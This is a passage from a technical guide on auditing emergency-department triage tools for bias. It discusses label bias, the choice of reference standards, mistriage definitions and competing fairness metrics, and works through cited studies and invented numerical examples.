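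## Deciding which triage decisions were correct

After setting its tolerance, a hospital still has to decide which patients were truly urgent, because every error rate in the audit depends on that choice. If the reference standard undercounts sick patients in one group, the audit will miss the tool's errors in that group.

Developers make a similar choice earlier, when they pick the label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use "label bias" to mean that the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters. An auditor who tests a tool against its own label learns how well the tool predicts that label in each group, but not whether the label is biased.

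### Seven possible standards

| Standard | What it measures | When available | How unequal care distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's ESI level | The nurse's judgement of danger and likely resources | Minutes after arrival | It repeats any bias at the triage desk |
| Expert review | The level that clinicians think the patient should have had | Weeks later | Reviewers see only what staff asked about and wrote down |
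| Hospital admission | A physician's decision that the patient needs a bed | Hours | Physicians may admit equally sick patients at different rates |
| Intensive care | Need for life support or close monitoring | Hours to days | Some patients who need it never get it, and early treatment spares others |
| Death | The worst outcome | Days to weeks | Better care prevents some deaths, and the hospital may not hear of deaths at home |
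| Resources used | The number of kinds of test and treatment | End of the visit | Patients who get fewer tests look less sick |
| Cost | Spending on care | Months, after billing | Patients with poor access to care look healthier |

Standards based on what happens close to triage are available for every patient but depend heavily on staff judgement. Intensive care admission and death depend less on judgement, but they are rare, and they miss patients who needed urgent care without being close to death. For example, a man with a twisted testicle needs surgery within hours but will almost certainly not be admitted to intensive care.

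### The 2019 study of a cost label

The best-known demonstration of label bias concerns software used outside the emergency department. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses extra nursing and primary care appointments. The researchers had access that outsiders rarely get to the tool's scores, inputs and label, and the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked physicians to consider those above the 55th. The developer had left race out of the inputs.

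Among patients scoring at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

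The cause was the label, which was the next year's medical costs. The model predicted these about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who used cost as the reference standard would have passed the tool. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues looked to other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way physicians treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

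The researchers then trained three new models, again without race, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs against 16.5% for the cost model, but both predicted all the outcomes reasonably well. A buyer could not have learned from ordinary accuracy figures that the choice of label nearly doubled the Black share of the group.

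Physicians who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. In simulations, that share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest patients in each score band. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

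Even the better label misses some illness, because a chronic condition goes on record only after the patient sees a doctor. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the study understated the gap. The main finding is still hard to dispute, because the blood pressure and laboratory results show that Black patients had more severe disease at the same score.

Auditors can now look for this problem with fairly little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients from the same kind of cost data. The paper reports that the method identified which of three outcomes (total cost, avoidable cost or chronic conditions) would produce the least bias.

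### Admission as a standard

Few triage tools predict cost, but many predict hospital admission. Admission can differ by race or ethnicity among similar patients, although it seems safer to use than cost because a physician decides on it after examining the patient. In the Boston adult records, Hispanic patients had 32% lower odds of admission than similar white patients at the same triage level, a larger gap than Coggan and colleagues found for Black patients.

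*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops et al., 2025) analysed 339,400 visits to one Boston paediatric emergency department between 2019 and 2024. Among matched children whom nurses had placed at triage level 2, Black children had 14% lower odds of admission than white children, and Hispanic children had 17% lower odds. At level 3, their odds were 33% and 25% lower. The gaps narrowed as heart rate, breathing and oxygen readings became more abnormal, which suggests that they arise mostly where physicians have discretion. The gaps do not show which group's admission rate was right, because physicians may have sent home Black and Hispanic children who needed admission, or admitted white children who did not need it.

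The team also trained a model to predict admission from these records and measured how much each input changed its predictions. A non-urgent triage level lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children than for white children, and an urgent level raised it more for white children. So two children at level 4 could get different predictions partly because of how physicians had treated earlier children of their race. The model's high AUC at the start of a visit, 0.921, measures agreement with the same unequal admission decisions, so an auditor who used admission as the only standard would probably have found nothing wrong.

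Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when a label is biased, adding an input can improve a model's predictions of the label but worsen its predictions of the true outcome. Suppose that among patients with the same symptoms and vital signs, those with private insurance are slightly less ill, but physicians admit them more often. Including insurance would make a model better at predicting admission and worse at predicting illness. In the simplest version of the proof, a developer should drop an input if its correlations with the label and with the true outcome have opposite signs after controlling for the other inputs. Nobody has data on the true outcome, so the developer has to argue for the second correlation from clinical knowledge.

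### Mistriage definitions in large studies

Researchers who study millions of visits cannot read every chart, so they write rules that classify each triage level from the electronic record. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) presents the most widely tested set, which was developed at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Five emergency physicians and three nurses sorted treatments by how critical they were. The top tier covers lifesaving care within an hour of arrival, such as a ventilator or a transfer to intensive care. The second tier includes the same care given later and some other urgent treatments. The rules count resources as the ESI handbook does, with a few omissions.

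| Nurse's level | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Fewer than two resources and no top- or second-tier treatment |
| 2 | A top-tier treatment | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | A top- or second-tier treatment | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | Two or more resources, any listed treatment, or admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, listed treatment or admission | Not possible |

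Under these rules, 3.3% of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments from 2016 to 2020 counted as undertriaged and 28.9% as overtriaged. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to 65.9% of the patients who received a top- or second-tier treatment. After adjustment, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than white patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage.

When the clinicians reviewed 200 charts without seeing the rules' verdicts, they reached the same verdict as the rules on 96% of them. The disagreements mostly involved pain, long consultations and social problems, which are poorly recorded in the charts. This is good evidence that the rules match the judgement of the people who wrote them, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are right, because both the rules and the reviewers relied on a record of the care patients received.

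That matters most where the rules count resources. If two patients at level 3 have the same abdominal pain, and a physician orders blood tests and a scan for one but only blood tests for the other, the first counts as correctly triaged and the second as overtriaged. If physicians regularly order less for one group, the rules will exaggerate overtriage in that group and hide undertriage at levels 4 and 5. Joseph, Landry and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores*, cite earlier research in which physicians ordered fewer diagnostic interventions for non-white patients, but note that these patients may more often have had non-urgent symptoms. In the Boston children's data, Black children had 24% lower odds than similar white children of receiving intravenous drugs, and Hispanic children had 22% lower odds of having a scan. Laboratory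 testing did not differ significantly.

The Kaiser figures on language may have the same problem. Adults whose primary language was not English had a 5% lower risk of undertriage than English speakers, the reverse of the pattern in children. Nurses may have been more careful with these adults, or physicians may have given them less treatment, and the rules do not show which explanation is right.

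The rules in Hoffmann and colleagues' study of children's mental health visits depended less on later treatment. For example, a child at level 3 whose first pain score was 7 or more counted as undertriaged whatever the physician did next. These rules are weakest where data are missing, because a child without a recorded pain score counted as having no severe pain. If nurses ask Spanish-speaking children about pain less often, the rules will miss more undertriage among them. Because the two sets of rules differ so much, comparing the 8.5% undertriage in that study with the 3.3% at Kaiser reveals little about which nurses did better.

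### Outcomes that depend on the triage decision

Triage affects a patient's care, which affects the outcome that auditors later use to judge the triage. Suppose a nurse places a woman with back pain at level 4, and a physician diagnoses muscle strain and sends her home. She actually has an aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, and dies at home. The hospital's record shows no scan, no admission and no intensive care, so by most of the standards above, level 4 was correct or even too urgent.

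Even a study that starts from known emergencies cannot find such cases. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) applied the Kaiser rules to 5,929 patients with a brain haemorrhage, an aortic dissection or a major heart attack, and classed 36.7% as undertriaged. They identified these patients by their emergency department diagnoses, so the study excludes anyone whose diagnosis the department missed. An audit based on admission would also count everyone who left without being seen as not needing a bed. The Boston adult records contain 5,826 such visits.

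Good treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. In an invented example, 100 patients in each of two groups have sepsis and will need intensive care unless someone treats them early. The tool flags 80 in each group. In group A, staff act quickly and keep 40 of the flagged patients out of intensive care. In group B, staff lose time finding interpreters and keep out only 20. An auditor who looks only at the patients who entered intensive care finds that the tool flagged 40 of 60 (67%) in group A and 60 of 80 (75%) in group B. The tool appears to work less well for group A, which got better care, even though it flagged the same share of patients who needed early treatment in both groups.

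Fast care can make a triage decision look wrong. Under the Kaiser rules, a heart attack patient who reached the catheterization laboratory within an hour counted as undertriaged unless the nurse had assigned level 1. The researchers did not use length of stay to judge how undertriage affected these patients. The "overtriaged" labels were even less reliable, and reviewers agreed with fewer than half of them. They often disagreed because a level 1 patient had passed through the department so quickly that staff there gave no critical treatment. Sax and colleagues excluded all 118 such cases.

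Judging a triage decision by its outcome also relies on information the nurse did not have. Only 48% of the patients with aortic dissection came in complaining of chest pain, and 30% were first assigned level 3 or below. Some of those levels may have been reasonable given the information available. In a fairness audit this is only a partial excuse, because the missing information may itself be the problem. If calling an interpreter would have revealed that the patient had a tearing pain, the patient's language contributed to the error.

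### The same tool against two standards

In another invented example, a tool has learned to predict which patients nurses would place at level 1 or 2. A hospital tests it on 1,000 patients from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses rated urgent | 200 | 150 |
| Of these, tool flagged | 160 (80%) | 120 (80%) |
| Nurses rated non-urgent | 800 | 850 |
| Of these, tool flagged | 80 (10%) | 85 (10%) |
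| Went to intensive care | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, tool flagged | 37 (74%) | 29 (58%) |

The tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups when judged against the nurses' ratings. When judged against intensive care admission, it misses 13 patients in group A and 21 in group B, a gap of 16 percentage points in the miss rate.

The nurses' ratings explain the whole gap. Nurses had rated 40 of the 50 intensive care patients in group A urgent, but only 30 of the 50 in group B. In both groups, the tool flagged 90% of the intensive care patients rated urgent (36 in group A and 27 in group B) and 10% of the rest (1 of 10 and 2 of 20). Because it treated patients with the same rating alike, it passed on most of the nurses' error.

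Admission to intensive care is also an imperfect standard. Suppose a chart review finds ten more patients in group B who needed intensive care but went to an ordinary ward. If the tool flagged none of them, its sensitivity in group B is 29 out of 60, or 48%. If it flagged all of them, its sensitivity is 39 out of 60, or 65%. The gap between the groups could be anywhere from 9 to 26 percentage points. An auditor who cannot recover the tool's output for those ten patients should report that range instead of a single figure.

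### Using several standards together

The care that patients received influences every standard in the table. Because the standards fail in different ways, an auditor learns more from using several than from using only the best one. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. Clinicians name the harm that the tool should help prevent, and choose the main standard closest to it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* suggests asking whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, and the same question suits an audit. The hospital records its choice before seeing results.
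2. The auditor finds out which label the developer used and does not make it the main standard. It remains useful as a comparison.
3. The auditor adds at least two standards with different weaknesses. For an emergency department these might be dangerous vital signs on arrival, and intensive care or death within a fixed number of days, including deaths and admissions elsewhere if the hospital can obtain them.
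4. The auditor tests each standard for bias. If patients with similar vital signs and complaints get admitted or scanned at different rates by group, that standard needs a warning beside its results.
5. If the tool is not yet in use, the hospital runs it silently, so that its output cannot affect anyone's care. The nurses' own triage still can.
6. Two clinicians review a random sample from each group, including patients whom the tool did not flag and patients who went home. They first judge the triage level from what was known on arrival, without seeing the patient's race or the tool's output, and only then read the rest of the chart.

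The standards will often disagree, and the pattern of disagreement is itself evidence about where the problem lies.

| Gap appears against | Gap does not appear against | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care or death | Nurses' levels | The tool has learned the nurses' errors | Compare the nurses' own sensitivity by group |
| Nurses' levels | Intensive care or death | The tool may be correcting the nurses, or there are too few severe cases to show a gap | Review charts where the nurse and the tool disagreed |
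| Admission or resources | Vital signs on arrival and blinded review | Physicians may treat the groups differently after triage | Compare tests and admissions for similar patients |
| Blinded review | Every recorded outcome | The records may be missing diagnoses or deaths in one group | Look for return visits and for deaths after discharge |
| Every standard | None | The tool probably does miss more urgent patients in one group | Look for the cause and begin correction |
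| None | Every standard | The tool may be fair, or all the standards may share a blind spot | Check who left unseen and whose records are incomplete |

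## Comparing error rates and calibration between groups

Once a hospital has defined which patients are urgent, an auditor can count the tool's errors in each group and compare them. The same tool can look fair by one common measure and unfair by another. When urgent illness is more common in one group than in another, no realistic tool can perform equally well for both groups on every common measure, so the hospital has to choose a main one.

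### The measures and what they mean for a waiting patient

Suppose the invented tool from the first section assesses 600 patients in group 1 and 400 in group 2. It flags 52 of the 60 urgent patients in group 1 and 28 of the 40 in group 2. It also wrongly flags 63 of the 540 non-urgent patients in group 1 and 27 of the 360 in group 2.

| Measure | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in sensitivity | Sensitivity in group 1 − sensitivity in group 2 | 87% − 70% = 17 points |
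| Gap in false-positive rate | False-positive rate in group 1 − false-positive rate in group 2 | 11.7% − 7.5% = 4.2 points |
| Equalized odds difference | The larger of those two gaps, ignoring the sign | 17 points |
| Calibration error within a group | Sort the group into bands of predicted risk. For each band, multiply its share of the group's patients by the absolute difference between predicted and observed risk. Add the results. | Needs the risk scores |
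| AUC within a group | Of all pairs of one urgent and one non-urgent patient from the group, the share in which the urgent patient has the higher score | Needs the risk scores |

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, use the same definitions in an audit procedure that they tested on synthetic patients.

The gap in sensitivity means that a seriously ill patient in group 2 has a 30% chance of being left in the waiting room unflagged, compared with 13% in group 1.

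Much of the research on these measures began in criminal justice, where a false positive can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. In triage, a false positive can instead move a patient with a sprained wrist ahead of other people. Group 1's higher false-positive rate therefore mostly helps its non-urgent patients, though some of them will get blood tests they did not need. It also delays the patients they overtake.

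In this example, group 2 gets fewer correct flags and fewer false ones, although 10% of patients in each group are urgent. That would happen if the tool scored everyone in group 2 too low. The equalized odds difference doesn't show this pattern because it gives only the size of the larger gap. An auditor should report both gaps with their signs.

A small calibration error can still matter to patients. Suppose that 300 of the 400 patients in group 2 have correct scores, while the other 100, as in the earlier example, have a predicted risk of 12% and a true risk of 20%. With a threshold of 15%, the tool flags none of those 100, although 20 of them are ill. The group's calibration error is only 2 points, because the 8-point error affects a quarter of the patients. The auditor should therefore also report the error in the worst band. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, that error averaged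 34 points, about five times the ordinary calibration error, although bands with few patients can inflate such figures.

Good calibration is not enough either. A tool that gave all 400 patients the group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to see first.

A group's AUC measures only how well the tool ranks that group's members against each other, but a waiting room contains both groups. A tool could rank patients perfectly within each group and still place every urgent patient in group 2 below the non-urgent patients in group 1. To detect this, the auditor can pair patients across groups and count how often an urgent patient from one group outranks a non-urgent patient from the other, with a separate count for each direction.

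### Errors on a five-level scale

The simplest way to apply these measures to ESI is to treat levels 1 and 2 as urgent and the rest as non-urgent. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models, calculates equalized odds this way. It also adapts calibration to tools that assign a level but no probability, by comparing how often women and men at the same level have an outcome such as hospital admission. If 30% of women at level 3 are admitted but only 20% of men are, level 3 understates women's needs, provided physicians admit both sexes on the same basis.

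With a single cut between levels 2 and 3, a level 1 patient whom the tool places at level 2 counts as correctly triaged, and a drop from level 2 to level 3 counts the same as a drop from level 1 to level 5. The auditor can avoid both problems by counting, for each group, the patients placed one level too low and those placed two or more levels too low.

The size of error counted can greatly affect a comparison of undertriage rates. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, compared two versions of a language-model triage tool on 10,030 Boston emergency visits, using the recorded ESI levels as the reference. One version undertriaged 67.1% of the 1,185 level 1 patients, and the other, which had added rules, undertriaged 85.1%, a difference of 18 percentage points. For errors of two or more levels, the rates were 1.9% and 45.1%, a difference of 43 points. *ELICITED*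 (2026), which tested language models that triage through conversation, also found that the ranking of models changed with the size of error counted. Comparisons between patient groups could change in the same way.

Auditors should also compare groups separately at each reference level. The better version undertriaged 13.1% of patients overall, but 67.1% at level 1 and 0.2% at level 3. A group with a larger share of level 1 patients would have a higher overall undertriage rate even if the tool's rate at each level were the same for every group.

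To combine errors into one figure, an auditor can weight them by harm. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, use a penalty of this kind to train a model:

Penalty for one patient = weight for the direction of the error × number of levels by which the tool was wrong

The weight for undertriage is larger than for overtriage. Suppose clinicians choose a weight of 3 for undertriage and 1 for overtriage, and the tool overtriages 10 of 100 patients by one level in each of two groups. In group A it also undertriages 10 patients by one level. In group B it undertriages two patients by one level and four by two levels. Group B has fewer undertriaged patients, but both groups have a total penalty of 40.

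That tie depends on counting a two-level error as exactly twice as bad as a one-level error. If the auditor squares the number of levels, group B's penalty rises to 64 while group A's stays at 40. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool* defends squared weights in a statistic that measures agreement between two triage systems, because moving a patient from red to green is worse than moving them from red to yellow. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that such weighted statistics greatly understate one-level disagreements. He adds that errors involving critically ill patients barely affect the result because such patients are rare. These problems are a good reason to publish the unweighted counts beside any weighted score.

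Measured delays can help clinicians set the weights. In Sax and colleagues' study of high-risk conditions, undertriaged patients with a type of brain haemorrhage waited 33 minutes longer than correctly triaged patients for an order for blood pressure drugs. Undertriaged patients with aortic dissection waited 18 minutes longer for a similar order. Undertriaged heart attack patients waited no longer for an electrocardiogram, probably because nurses in those departments order one within minutes whatever the triage level. The harm from the same one-level error can therefore vary widely with the complaint and the department's other safeguards.

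Comparing both undertriage and overtriage also helps to identify the problem. In Hoffmann and colleagues' study of children, Spanish-speaking families had more undertriage than English-speaking families but less overtriage (53.4% against 57.4%), which suggests that nurses tended to rate their children as less urgent. At Kaiser Permanente, Black adults had more of both errors than white adults. This looks more like poorer judgement of their condition in general, which raising everyone's triage level would not fix.

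### Why the measures conflict

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are truly urgent. A nurse would like it to be the same for every group, so that a flag indicates the same chance of urgency whichever group the patient belongs to. Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 50% and a sensitivity of 80% in each of two groups, which differ only in the share of patients who are urgent.

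| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 100 | 200 |
| Urgent and flagged (80% of the urgent) | 80 | 160 |
| False alarms (equal to correct flags, because half of all flags are correct) | 80 | 160 |
| Not urgent | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 80 ÷ 900 = 8.9% | 160 ÷ 800 = 20% |

A non-urgent patient in group B is more than twice as likely to get a flag, although the tool is equally sensitive in both groups and its flags are equally reliable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that predict reoffending, gives the general formula. If *p* is the share of patients who are urgent and PPV is the positive predictive value:

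False-positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × sensitivity

A group's false-positive rate follows from its positive predictive value (PPV), its sensitivity and *p*, the share of its patients who are urgent. Multiplying *p* by the sensitivity gives the correct flags per patient. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV gives the false alarms per patient, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives the false-positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm.

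A hospital could require a false-positive rate of 8.9% in both groups while keeping the positive predictive value at 50%. Group B would then have 71 false alarms and therefore only 71 correct flags. The tool would miss 129 of the group's 200 urgent patients, compared with 40 before.

Differences in *p* can be larger than this in practice. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) predicted admission using Boston records in which 39% of white patients' visits and 14% of Black patients' visits ended in admission. Some of that difference may come from unequal decisions by physicians, so a biased reference standard can create or exaggerate the conflict.

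Some researchers conclude that unequal false-positive rates are not evidence of unfairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate can fall even if the tool treats the patients already in the data no differently. If 300 more people from group B came in with mild coughs and the tool flagged none of them, the false-positive rate would drop from 20% to 14.5%. The rate can also fall when a tool's predictions for a group get worse. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that people confuse a group's false-positive rate with an individual's risk of suffering an error. These researchers instead treat miscalibration and unjustified differences in thresholds as evidence of unfairness.

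Similar doubts apply to sensitivity. If urgent patients in one group more often arrive with obvious signs, such as very low blood pressure, even the best possible model will catch more of them. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that such gaps persist with unlimited, representative data. They distinguish several situations, and two are especially useful for triage:

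- The same symptoms carry the same risk in both groups, but one group has more patients with dangerous symptoms. A good model is then calibrated in both groups and has unequal error rates.
- An illness looks the same in both groups but is more common in one. A model that does not use group membership then has equal error rates, but its scores overstate the risk in one group and understate it in the other.

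Pfohl and colleagues recommend a second, controlled comparison. The auditor weights the whole patient population to match the group in question on characteristics such as complaints and vital signs, then compares the tool's performance in the two. If the gap disappears, the mix of patients accounts for it, but the tool may still be at fault. A model that handles vague symptoms badly will do worse in any group that often has them, and the adjustment can make this flaw look like a mere difference between populations.

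A gap in sensitivity deserves action even when its cause is benign, because it means the tool left a larger share of seriously ill people waiting in one group than in another. The controlled comparison helps the hospital decide whether to change the model or collect better information at the desk.

### Predicted waiting times in 173,856 visits

Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, studied adults triaged at ESI level 3 at one urban US trauma centre from 2019 to 2021. They excluded other levels because sicker patients rarely waited and those at levels 4 and 5 went to a fast track. The model predicted whether a patient would wait at least 30 minutes for a room after triage, as 48% did. The researchers trained it on 70% of the visits and tested it on the rest.

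| Group | Long waits the model missed | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 24% | 26% | 69% | 0.81 |
| Women | 18% | 33% | 74% | 0.81 |
| White | 24% | 25% | 70% | 0.81 |
| Black | 24% | 26% | 72% | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 15% | 38% | 73% | 0.81 |
| Insured | 23% | 26% | 71% | 0.82 |
| Uninsured | 17% | 35% | 72% | 0.80 |

An auditor who looked only at AUC would have seen almost no difference between groups. The positive predictive values are also close, but the error rates differ. The formula predicts this difference because 54% of Hispanic patients and 44% of white patients had long waits. The model predicted long waits more readily for Hispanic patients, so it missed fewer of their long waits and raised more false alarms.

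Wang and colleagues consider a missed long wait the more serious error, so they conclude that the model performed better for women, Hispanic patients and uninsured patients. That conclusion is reasonable if staff use the forecast to check on people who will be waiting a long time. It would be a poor description of how these patients fared, because they also waited the longest, and an accurate forecast can leave waits as unequal as before.

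The study also shows why an auditor should check how a familiar metric was calculated. Its "equalized odds difference" is the sum of the two gaps, whereas the usual definition takes the larger one. The sums for sex (0.12), white and Hispanic patients (0.22) and insurance (0.13) all exceeded the researchers' limit of 0.1, which they traced to a rule of thumb from US employment law. Under the usual definition, the rounded figures in the table give 0.07, 0.13 and 0.09, so only the difference between white and Hispanic patients exceeds the limit.

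Adding signed gaps can also hide a serious problem. If a tool's sensitivity is 10 points lower in one group and its false-positive rate is 10 points higher, the tool serves that group worse on both measures, but the gaps add up to zero. The study's "equalized odds ratio" divides one gap by the other and can produce false alarms. It flagged the comparison of white and Black patients as unfair even though their error rates were almost identical.

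### Triage by age and sex in a German emergency department

In *One Size Fits None*, Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested a model that reads ambulance records and assigns one of four Manchester triage colours (green, yellow, orange or red). The model combines a language model with vital signs and expert rules, which the developers added to catch more of the most urgent cases. Of the 9,001 cases, 124 were labelled red.

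| Group | Red cases | Sensitivity for red | Positive predictive value for red | Sensitivity for orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 77 | 87% | 27% | 57% |
| Women | 46 | 85% | 16% | 49% |
| Children under 18 | 18 | 78% | 30% | 40% |
| Over 85 | 16 | 88% | 16% | 44% |
| Age not recorded | 6 | 67% | 36% | 45% |

For red cases, the difference between men and women is the reverse of the pattern in the waiting-time study. Sensitivity is nearly equal, and the published counts imply a false-positive rate of about 4% for both sexes. But a red flag was correct for 27% of the men who got one and only 16% of the women. The main reason is that more of the men were labelled red (1.8%, compared with 1.0% of the women). This result would occur in Pfohl and colleagues' second situation, where an illness looks the same in both groups but is more common in one. Nurses might still learn to take red flags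 for women less seriously, which could harm the women who really are red.

The 8-point gap for orange cases may matter more, since it is based on 413 men and 378 women. Its meaning is unclear, because sensitivity for orange counts a patient as missed whether the model chose yellow, which is undertriage, or red, which is overtriage. The figures for children and for patients with no recorded age are based on so few red cases that chance could explain them.

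Roller and colleagues also report that a manual check found about 30% of the labels to be wrong, and they mention that staff tend to overtriage children. Staff may therefore have given too high a priority to some of the children whom the model "missed". The researchers propose publishing results by group in something like a medicine's package leaflet, while working to improve the model for the groups it serves worst, rather than withholding every model that performs unequally.

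### Choosing the main measure

Roy and colleagues choose the measure by asking who reads the score, what they do next, and how much harm each kind of error causes. The answers differ between emergency department tools.

| Tool | Who uses it, and for what | More harmful error | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended triage level | A nurse, to set the patient's place in the queue | Undertriage | Gap in undertriage at a fixed alarm rate, by number of levels |
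| Sepsis alert | A nurse or response team, to decide whom to examine at once | A missed case | Gap in sensitivity at a fixed alarm rate |
| Admission forecast | Bed managers, to plan from the percentage itself | A risk that is too high or too low | Calibration within groups |
| Ranked list with no threshold | A clinician, working from the top down | A sick patient placed below a healthier one | AUC within and across groups |
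| Symptom checker | A patient at home, to decide whether to seek care | Usually undertriage | Gap in undertriage, with overtriage beside it |

The choice can also depend on the hospital. Lett and colleagues suggest that fair calibration matters most for an admission model in a hospital where some ethnic groups already wait much longer for a bed, while a low false-negative rate matters most if the worry is sending sick people home. They leave the final choice to future work with the communities affected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends calibration for a score that a physician reads against a single threshold, and equal false-negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look. A triage recommendation is closer to the screening test, because a nurse or physician will see the patient anyway and the main danger is delay.

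### Undertriage at a fixed alarm rate

Any tool can reduce undertriage by flagging more people. Roller and colleagues' model caught 45% of red cases overall and 28% of those in children without its expert rules. With the rules it caught 86% and 78%, so the gap between children and the overall figure narrowed from 17 percentage points to 8. But the published figures imply that the number of patients flagged red rose from about 130 to about 510. The missed cases alone don't show how much of the improvement came from distinguishing red cases more accurately and how much from flagging about four times as many patients.

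An auditor can compare versions of a triage tool fairly by fixing the alarm rate. The department first decides how many flags its staff can act on, perhaps 170 per 1,000 arrivals. The auditor then sets each version's threshold to produce that many flags and counts the urgent patients it misses in each group. A version that misses fewer urgent patients in the worst-served group has improved without adding to the staff's workload. This is the strongest reason to make missed urgent patients in that group, at a fixed alarm rate, the main measure for a triage tool.

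The limit on flags should apply to the department as a whole. In the example with 10% and 20% of patients urgent, the tool flags 160 people in group A and 320 in group B. If each group could have only 240 flags, group B would lose 80 despite having twice as many urgent patients. *EQUITRIAGE* has a similar weakness in its primary measure, which compares the shares of women and men placed at level 1 or 2 without accounting for how many in each group were urgent.

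### Overtriage when beds are scarce

Concentrating on undertriage leaves out the harm that false positives cause in a full department. Lett and colleagues describe this harm as spread across all waiting patients through overcrowding. They therefore trained their models to keep overall accuracy high while reducing the false-negative rate in the worst-served group.

Current tools do not avoid this trade-off. In *AcuityBench* (2026), no language model had both the least undertriage and the least overtriage. Heerschap and colleagues report an "acceptable accuracy" of 86% for the better version of their tool, a measure that accepts ratings one level too urgent. That version overtriaged 66% of level 3 patients, almost 2,600 people, most of whom would have joined the 4,872 patients already at level 2. If the level 2 queue grows by more than half, the sickest patients in it may wait longer even though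 the tool rated them correctly.

A measure called net benefit, which Pfohl and colleagues also use, puts both errors on one scale:

Net benefit = (urgent patients flagged − *w* × false alarms) ÷ all patients

Here *w* is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the harm of one missed urgent patient. Per 1,000 arrivals, the invented tool flags 80 of the 100 urgent patients and raises 90 false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 85 but raise 240 false alarms. On a quiet morning, clinicians might judge one missed patient to be as bad as 50 false alarms. The lower threshold then has the higher net benefit, 0.080 against 0.078. On a night with no free beds, they might judge one missed patient to be as bad as only 10 false alarms, and the lower threshold then has the lower net benefit, 0.061 against 0.071. The two thresholds have equal net benefit when one missed patient is judged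 as bad as 30 false alarms.

Net benefit depends on how common urgent illness is in a group, so an auditor should use it to compare two versions of a tool within the same group, not to compare groups.

A fixed alarm rate limits the total number of false alarms but does not control how they are divided between groups. In the first example, the two groups had the same share of urgent patients, but 11.7% of non-urgent patients in group 1 and 7.5% in group 2 moved up the queue by mistake. When beds are scarce, some of those mistakes push group 2's patients further back. The audit plan should therefore give overtriage its own tolerance, and the auditor should run a separate check of both errors for the hours when the department is full.

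## Measuring gaps in small and poorly recorded local groups

An audit can compare two groups only if the hospital's records show who belongs to each and each group has enough urgent patients. Small communities often meet neither condition. This section's main example is a hypothetical hospital whose emergency department receives 60,000 visits a year. People from a local Haitian community make 3% of those visits, or 1,800. About 2% of visits are critical, meaning the patient dies in the hospital or needs intensive care, so the community has about 36 critical cases a year. The hospital wants to know whether its triage tool misses a larger share of critical patients from this community than of other critical patients.

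### Missing and wrong entries

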